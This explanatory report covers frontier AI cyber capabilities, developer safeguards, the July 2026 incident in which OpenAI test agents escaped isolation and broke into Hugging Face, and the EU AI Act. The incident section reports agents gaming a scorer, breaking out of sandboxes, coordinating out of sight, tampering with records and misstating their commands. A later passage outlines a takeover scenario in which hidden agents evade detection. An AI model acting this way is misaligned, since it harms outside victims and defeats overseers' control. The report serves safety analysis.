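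Anthropic's researchers worried more about the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into exploits and combine them into a complete attack, which *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model linked several flaws to get from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine. Anthropic attributes these skills to the model's general ability at programming and reasoning. If that is right, companies that train models to program better will probably also make them better at hacking.

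Anthropic gave the model to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. By June, about 150 organisations had received the model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

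Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else because it did not yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to refine those safeguards first on a less risky model. It also expected other developers, including some less careful ones, to reach the same level soon, and it wanted the owners of important software to have a head start.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own trials. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated company network for practising cyberattacks. The model starts inside the network and needs 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best.

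In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three for the April version. With so few attempts, that rise could be luck. But the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had never done. Both versions had the same name, so results from a single test before launch may not apply to the model that customers use later.

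AISI also tracks a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in an expert's working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. If the horizon h doubles every d months, then after t months it is

h(t) = h(0) × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon would become about 2.8 times as long at the first rate and about 5.9 times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI does not know whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

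The figures for the newest models are rough. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI cannot tell how long a task must be before the model starts to fail. Most of the task times are experts' estimates rather than measurements. AISI also limited how much text a model could process on each task, which makes the models look weaker than they are. The 4.7-month estimate is more reliable. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and METR's separate tests of software tasks imply 4.2 months.

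A range is also much easier to attack than a well-run company. The Last Ones has no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. In a real network, someone might notice the intruder at step 10 and disconnect the machine. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against good defences. AISI had given the model network access and told it to attack, so the tests measured its ability to attack and not its tendency to do so.

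### How a test result leads to a safeguard

Developers use capability thresholds to turn results like these into decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, High and Critical, and works roughly like this:

1. OpenAI describes an ability that could lead to severe harm.
2. It runs automated tests, and experts try the model on harder targets.
3. It decides whether the model has reached the threshold, or whether the evidence is too close to rule that out.
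4. A model rated High needs safeguards before release. One rated Critical needs them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.
5. OpenAI releases the model only if it judges that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

The fourth step takes the capability view further than Anthropic's decision did. OpenAI requires protection against a Critical model even if it has no customers, because it is already connected to the people and machines that train it.

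A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. When experts tested Astra on a hardened browser, it built an attack that took over the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also found a way to go from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

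OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For other users, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added filters and a monitor that can stop suspicious activity. When OpenAI tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, and an attacker can ask more than once, so the filters and monitor have to catch what the model doesn't refuse.

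Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but the task stops for customers who run Astra through their own software.

OpenAI's definition depends on words like "many" and "hardened", and OpenAI decides whether a model meets it, as developers do with their biology ratings. The definition at least commits the company to a description that outsiders can check against the evidence. Anthropic gave no threshold score for withholding Mythos Preview in its April announcement.

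### One model in two forms

Anthropic kept this level of ability from the public for about two months. In June it released a new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the organisations that already had the preview. Anthropic had made general release conditional on safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. ITPro reported that when Fable detected a high-risk request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer it.

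Anthropic used the same arrangement for its latest versions, which it described on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable's filters block exploit writing, most biology research and penetration testing, which means attacking a network to find its weaknesses, usually at the owner's request. Organisations that need this kind of help can apply for Mythos, and since 6 October the cybersecurity programme has had three levels of access. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), business customers outside the programme can also use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. This gives them the model's skill at finding bugs through a much narrower connection than a general chatbot would provide.

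In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than the previous version. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the filters have become more accurate, but the drop alone can't confirm this, because the requests that are no longer blocked could come from researchers or attackers.

OpenAI has a similar plan for Astra. Everyone will get the same model, but only vetted users will be able to use its strongest cyber skills. OpenAI has said it will keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions and will widen access through its Daybreak programmes.

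### Unpatched software as the weak point

A defender of the connection view can accept all of AISI's results and still argue that this case supports their view. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so if Fable is safe enough for the public and Mythos is not, the difference must come from the filters and the vetting, which control what passes between the model and its users.

In the connection view, the danger also depends on weaknesses in the software under attack. Once OpenBSD's maintainers had fixed the 27-year-old flaw, no model, however capable, could exploit it on an updated machine. AISI's advice to organisations was mostly ordinary security practice, such as installing updates, controlling who has access and keeping logs.

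Defenders can use the same skill to find the flaws first. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that each round of work with its models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. If this continues, capable models could eventually make software harder to attack than it was before they existed. But Grinstead added that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the previous version's results in Mozilla's searches. Firefox still contained flaws the earlier model had missed, so software that current models can't break may still be vulnerable to later ones.

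### Every reachable flaw as a possible connection

A good reply in favor of the capability view is that limits on a system's connections are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. The diary software in the opening section's medical practice refused deletions, but this protects patients only if the software has no flaw that the assistant can find. Least privilege has the same weakness. An ordinary account on a Linux server limits what an agent can do until the agent finds a chain of flaws like the one Mythos Preview found and gets full control.

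A model with this skill could use any flaw it can reach as a new connection. To judge its exposure, the practice would have to know both the assistant's logins and the vulnerabilities in everything those logins lead to, including ones the software's makers haven't discovered.

A model that can't run code or reach a network can't attack anything directly. In The Last Ones, AISI gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both kinds of access. Mythos Preview could not have begun without it, and Opus 4.6 lacked the skill to finish even with it, so the harm would require both access and skill.

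Either a malicious user or the model's own tendencies must also direct the skill at a target. Anthropic tested its models' tendency to break out in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The models became better at hacking over the same period, so greater capability did not bring a greater tendency to break out. However, the 5.2 models suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, and Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Breaking out had already caused real harm in July, when agents broke into Hugging Face.

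### Whether Mythos Preview was off the trend

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, thought Anthropic had exaggerated. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he objected that the company had tested the model on targets with an important protection switched off. He also argued that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than its predecessors. ClawdBytes (2026), summarizing a later post by Marcus, adds that the model was on trend on an index that combines many benchmarks. The AI companies' Frontier Model Forum likewise wrote that the latest models follow long-term trends and are not a sudden jump.

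AISI's finding that Mythos Preview beat the trend doesn't necessarily contradict this. AISI measured cyber tasks, while the index averages many skills. A steady improvement can also look sudden when a task has many steps. Suppose a model has the same chance p of getting through each of 32 steps and can't retry. Its chance of finishing is p^32. At 90% per step it finishes about 3% of the time, at 96% about 27%, and at 98% about 52%. A modest gain on single steps can therefore look like a new danger when measured by completed attacks.

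The trend also matters less to the release decision than Marcus's criticism implies. A model that reaches a dangerous level in line with the trend is as dangerous as one that reaches it early. His complaint about easy targets was stronger, and it still applies to AISI's ranges, which have no defenders. It applies less to OpenAI's September tests of Astra, which used a hardened browser and operating system, although OpenAI was testing its own model.

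Epoch AI, a research organisation, raises another doubt: GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch brought no catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but weaker evidence that the restriction was unnecessary, because an attacker may need months to plan a serious attack and the victim may take even longer to notice it.

### How long withholding can help

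Anthropic can restrict its own model but not other companies'. Open-weight models pose the greatest difficulty because no developer can monitor their use or withdraw access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best of these models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

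The estimate rests mainly on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It matched February's Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks and the previous November's Opus 4.5 on the ranges. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a range would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either Claude model. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, but an attacker could afford about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

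AISI calls the lag a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. If the same lag held for Mythos Preview, open-weight models would catch up between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned that they might not catch up by then, because no open-weight model had yet repeated the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring.

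On 29 September, Willison (2026) quoted new results from Anthropic's security researchers. On 100 tasks that required a working exploit, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, took full control of the target program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never succeeded. On this test, an open-weight model had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview within six months.

Other tests show a larger gap, especially in writing exploits. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at detecting vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, but only 54.4% at writing exploits, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, far behind the leading US models on offensive tasks. If open-weight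 models learn to find flaws before they learn to exploit them, defenders benefit, because they can fix a flaw without being able to exploit it.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that withholding Mythos has put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can now run near-frontier agents in secret while most defenders can't use the best model. Anthropic has since widened access, which answers part of the objection. A small firm with one IT employee may never apply for Mythos, but it still benefits when Apple or Microsoft uses it to find a flaw and sends out an update.

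The preparation time is therefore most useful to people who install updates quickly. A hospital that takes a year to update its machines would probably still have the old flaws by the time open-weight models could exploit them, and Anthropic's vetting of its own customers would not protect it.

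## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack it, whereas in the Mythos Preview test, AISI chose the target and told the model to attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

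Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports dated 26 August. One is by OpenAI, and the other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove confidential details.

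### From a hacking test to another company's servers

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent gets software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag, as proof that the attack worked. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

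Each agent was supposed to work alone, but all of them could install software through the same internal service. That service had flaws its developer didn't know about, and the agents found them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents leave notes for one another on the shared service, and some reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents exchanging messages during an ExploitGym test. They advise that the test can continue. |
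| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the service. Staff discover that agents had gained administrator control of it, rebuild it, close the routes they know about and resume testing. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 10–11 July | An agent finds login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Agents get into the company's servers the next day. |
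| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and makes the connection public. |

Agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of 11 July. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's machines. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, and all 11 main coordinators were gone by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues could not explain why. Hugging Face expelled the remaining agents, but nobody knows how far the full group would have got.

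The damage was small for such a deep intrusion. The agents copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for several internal systems. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. According to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to hacking tests.

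Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, largely with the help of its own AI. OpenAI was slower to understand what its agents had done. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a separate alert led OpenAI staff to examine what the agents had been doing inside the company. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

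Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the main US law against computer crime. He compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

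### What the agents were after

The agents were apparently trying to get a passing score. Many had received impossible exercises, in which the flag could not be retrieved through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any model. Unsolved exercises made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer before submitting them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not in fact running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

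OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were looking for solutions to copy. The two explanations overlap. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Roughly 60 were mainly seeking information about the scorer. Under either explanation, the agents had no grievance against Hugging Face. Hugging Face engineer Adrien Carreira told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

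The agents' written reasoning shows that they often recognised the attack as outside their task. One justified carrying on because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea because it would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. The agents applied some limits but not others, and none of them tried to alert a human.

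The break-in fits Russell's prediction that a capable system would acquire resources for nearly any objective. The agents had a modest objective, a test score, and gathered passwords, servers and administrator rights in pursuit of it. Some also risked failing their own exercises to get information for the group, which would not be expected if each were simply maximising its own score. OpenAI thinks it unintentionally encouraged this by training models to collaborate.

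The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, which weakens the evidence about motives. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, so they could not rule out that it misled them.

### The case that faulty isolation caused it

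On the connection view, the break-in was possible because OpenAI had failed to remove the agents' connection to the internet. The agents could not have reached Hugging Face from a machine with no route to the internet. OpenAI had given thousands of them access to the same service, which could fetch material from outside, and relied on that service to block improper requests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late June, staff saw agents using the service as a message board and let the test continue. In early July, they learned that agents had taken control of the service, but they resumed testing with a rebuilt version.

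OpenAI says in its defence that agents need to install software to do realistic work, and that its controls reflected the danger as it understood it at the time. This explains why the service was there, but the test may not have required it, since OpenAI could have loaded the necessary software in advance. A large model runs on its own servers, so it needs some link to the test machine, but that link can be limited to commands and replies. After the break-in, OpenAI removed the service from this research environment altogether.

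In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the recklessness of the experiment mattered more than the intelligence of the model. He points out that millions of software developers use similar agents with few problems, whereas OpenAI added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released the agents into "poorly fenced digital wilds". He likens this to putting experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest.

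### The case that capability made the connection

On the capability view, the service connected the agents to Hugging Face only because they could find and exploit flaws in the service. A weaker program could only have used it to install software. A careful engineer listing the agents' connections on 7 July would have included the service but had no reason to include Hugging Face's servers, internal messages or cloud accounts. The agents created those connections themselves, using each credential to look for the next.

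OpenAI's failed repair is the best evidence for this reading. On 5 and 6 July, staff who knew they had a problem closed the agents' route to the internet and put a rebuilt service online. Less than 48 hours later, agents reached the internet again by another route. Closing the known route was not enough against a system that could find routes staff didn't know about, as Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws had already suggested.

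The agents' numbers made this more likely. If each of n agents independently has a chance p of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of getting out. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one gets out is about 70%. The message board then let the others use what one had found. GPT-5.6 Sol agents, for example, reproduced an attack on a Hugging Face server and used credentials that others had posted. A group like this is in some respects as capable as its luckiest member, so testing one agent alone would underestimate the group.

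Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the cooperation the most worrying part and fears that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than people do (*Import AI 471*, 2026). The record is more mixed. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached, but they also saw agents duplicate work, quarrel and follow confident predictions that turned out wrong. The agents produced 70,000 messages and files but never established that the scorer would have accepted their answers.

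### Changing the system and removing the connection

If OpenAI had run much weaker agents in the same environment, the break-in would almost certainly not have happened, because the agents would have failed the impossible exercises and stopped. This is the clearest difference from the MCAS crashes, where a slightly more capable program would have been safer. More capable agents might have broken in faster, and they would still have had a reason to cheat because they could not have solved the impossible exercises honestly.

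Ability was only part of what set these agents apart. OpenAI says the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and was trained in persistence and collaboration. The 95% share of agents on the research model doesn't prove that it was more inclined to attack, because the reports don't give the number of agents of each kind that OpenAI launched. But a test after the incident does point to propensity. OpenAI measured how often models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get, even though their skills were the same.

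That is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, and running many agents can cancel much of the gain. In the invented example, a hundredfold reduction would lower each agent's chance of getting out to one in 100,000, and the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents got out would fall from 70% to about 1%. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and with 50,000 the chance would still be 39%.

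OpenAI closed the known routes, which delayed the agents by less than two days. Also removing the service and every other path to the internet would have prevented the attack. One narrower permission would have been enough to prevent the database accidents, but stopping these agents would have required cutting off whole categories of access, including access that looked harmless.

The harm needed both a capable system and a route out, but the route was much easier to change in this test, because a hacking exercise can run offline and OpenAI had two months of warnings. Faulty isolation is therefore the better explanation of why this break-in was not prevented. That explanation is much less reassuring about ordinary use, because an agent that books travel or maintains a website can't do its job offline.

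Later events suggest the problem was not limited to one model. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator control of the shared service and then of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. That model belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different later training. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, and that incidents involving AISI and a company called Irregular were separate.

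Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. If several organisations had such trouble, a single careless setup at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation. Poor isolation may be common, or capable agents may be defeating isolation that people used to think was good. The failed repair in early July is evidence for the second explanation, but only at OpenAI.

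### Cyber damage or a warning of worse

Newport expects more incidents like this. He describes the future harm as "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and thinks companies could avoid it by following ordinary research safety rules. He is confident that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build a superintelligent system, because he thinks that would take many technical innovations beyond making language models larger.

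In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity, Ajeya Cotra draws a far darker conclusion from the same incident. She says the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers. She had expected a few agents leaving occasional notes, but found organised projects that outlasted the agents that began them. For instance, the agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another with more time left.

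In Cotra's scenario, a takeover begins inside an AI company. Agents keep a hidden group of copies running there and interfere with the systems that would detect them. They recruit newer and more capable models as the company builds them. Meanwhile, the company hands over more of its work to AI, until the hidden group controls the company's AI development. Governments and armies that depend on the company's AI are then vulnerable too. In late August 2026, Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months.

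Newport doesn't really answer this. The early steps in Cotra's story require skilled hackers that stay hidden, and hundreds of agents had just shown much of the hacking skill. Superintelligence comes later in her story, if it comes at all. But "halfway" is an impression, not a measurement, and the remaining steps may be much harder than the ones already taken. They also depend on people continuing to delegate after repeated warnings. The agents in July were trying to get a test score, and most of their cooperation was for that purpose. Neither report shows a plan that would have continued after the test.

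Whether agents try to deceive people is probably the best evidence to watch. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. These were small experiments aimed at the imagined scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from humans. Cotra replies that the same techniques would falsify the records humans read, and that agents could easily have aimed them at people. A later incident in which agents used them to deceive people would support her view much more strongly than another noisy break-in.

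80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* likewise treats the attack as a warning, and calls it the first known case of a company losing control of its AI so badly that a human who did the same things would have committed a serious felony. That description of the severity is fair, and it is compatible with Newport's forecast. Platformer reported that the incident had started a new discussion of whether lawmakers should push for ways to pace the development of the most advanced models.

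### What OpenAI changed

Most of the measures OpenAI had announced by 26 August limit what its models can connect to. It requires risky code to run inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers with restricted access to the real computer running them. Two separate layers of network controls surround the virtual machines, so one undiscovered flaw should no longer be enough to let a model out. High-risk tests may not reach the internet, either directly or through another service, but work that needs web pages can use a store of saved ones. OpenAI also uses its own models to search for weaknesses in these barriers, which is sensible if similar models will be trying to get past them.

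Better monitoring leaves the connections in place but gives an agent less time to misuse them. OpenAI has expanded a system in which one model checks another's written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating or escape. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans.

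In June, someone received an alert and let the test run. The more important change may therefore be that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This kind of monitoring also depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing. The agents tampered with records of their actions but showed little sign of trying to disguise their reasoning, though a future model might.

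OpenAI also stopped the system itself. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July it had shut down nearly all work with the research model's family and locked away the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. These measures immediately removed a particular combination of ability and propensity, whatever flaws remained in the network. They are limited as a lasting remedy, because the skills came from general progress in training and OpenAI released Astra in September.

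Withholding a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI never meant to release the research model, which caused the damage while it was still in internal use. An unreleased model can be as dangerous to outsiders as a released one if researchers keep testing it online. The relevant precaution is to protect models during development, as OpenAI requires for those rated Critical.

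Changing what models tend to do is the slowest remedy and perhaps the most valuable. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that the training had sometimes rewarded the behaviour it now regretted. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received full credit. Over one training run, attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment became more frequent. OpenAI plans to penalise such behaviour and to intervene during training when it exceeds set limits.

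Customers, however, want much of the same behaviour. An agent that tries another approach when the obvious one fails is useful, and OpenAI admits that it often wants clever shortcuts. Removing impossible exercises from the test would be an easy way to take away one strong incentive, but customers will also ask for things that can't be done. An agent then has to recognise that it should give up, even though its training mostly rewarded it for finishing.

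## The EU AI Act: one law with both tests

OpenAI mostly chose its own remedies after the Hugging Face break-in, but the EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that develop AI and organisations that use it. The Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, contains one test based on a system's use and another based on its capabilities. It classes an AI system as "high-risk" if it is meant for certain uses, however crude the system is. It classes a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products, as having "systemic risk" if it is among the most capable.

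Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market. The deployer, an organisation that uses a system in its work, has fewer.

### High-risk uses

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by a law in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess the product before sale. The German regulator's page *High-risk AI systems* (Bundesnetzagentur) gives the laws on toys and medical devices as examples. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

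Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for someone else's assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, but must document their reasoning.

Under Articles 8 to 15, a provider of a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks, document how it works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The system also has to be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. Later articles require providers to manage quality, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. Under Article 26, deployers have to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system.

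Capability plays almost no part in deciding which systems are high-risk. A mediocre model and an excellent one used for the same job get the same classification, much as the connection view would suggest. But once a system is classified as high-risk, its quality matters because it must meet requirements on accuracy and robustness.

The Act also applies only to AI. Under its definition, a system has to infer from its inputs how to produce an output, so a fixed rule like MCAS probably would not count as AI, whatever it controlled.

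Human approval doesn't change the classification either. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that the Commission considers oversight a requirement for high-risk systems, not a way to avoid the label. The FAA's argument that people review SMART's suggestions would therefore not by itself keep a similar tool out of the category.

### Models with systemic risk

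Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. The law also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic, such as multiplications) to train it.

For language models, a common estimate of the training computation is

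C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is over the line. With half as many parameters and the same text it would need 9 × 10^24, just under it.

The Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024) begins with the number of parameters, the training data and the computation. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also lists the number of users and access to tools. Those are connections, so even the Act's capability test depends partly on what people have connected a model to.

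Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to give technical information to companies that build on the model and, on request, to the authorities. The provider must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model has systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to test it, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce the systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure. The risks include biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The duties under both articles apply even if customers mostly use the model for routine tasks such as writing emails.

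### From a writing aid to the power grid

Suppose a developer sells access to the larger model in the example above. A software company uses it to build a writing aid, and an electricity supplier buys the writing aid for its office staff. A year later, the supplier's engineers connect it to control-room data. The table shows who would have which duties once all the rules apply.

| Stage | Model developer | Software company | Electricity supplier |
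|---|---|---|---|
| The model goes on sale | Notify the Commission; meet Articles 53 and 55 | None yet | None yet |
| Staff use the writing aid for letters | Same duties; give the software company technical information | Transparency duties under Article 50, such as marking generated text where required | Support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) |
| It forecasts electricity demand | No change | No change | Probably no high-risk duties |
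| It detects faults and supports decisions about shutting down parts of the grid | No change | Help the supplier comply, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses (Article 25) | A high-risk provider's duties, as well as a deployer's |

In the last row, the supplier takes on a provider's duties because it changed the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains this rule, which is in Article 25(1). If the software company had sold the tool for grid control, it would have been the provider and the supplier only the deployer. The supplier could assess its own compliance, because biometrics is the only Annex III area in which an outside body may have to assess compliance.

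The developer's duties don't grow when its model is used in the control room, even though a mistake there could cut off a hospital's electricity. The supplier would also have the same duties if it switched to a weaker model below the compute threshold. The two tests are connected mainly through the technical information that the developer has to give the supplier. If the developer's testing has shown that the model is good at breaking into computers, the supplier needs to know that before giving the model a control-room login.

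#### Where the line runs in the control room

Whether a grid tool is high-risk depends on whether it is a safety component. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, narrowed the definition of that term. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Its introduction excludes tools that only assist users or make a service more efficient.

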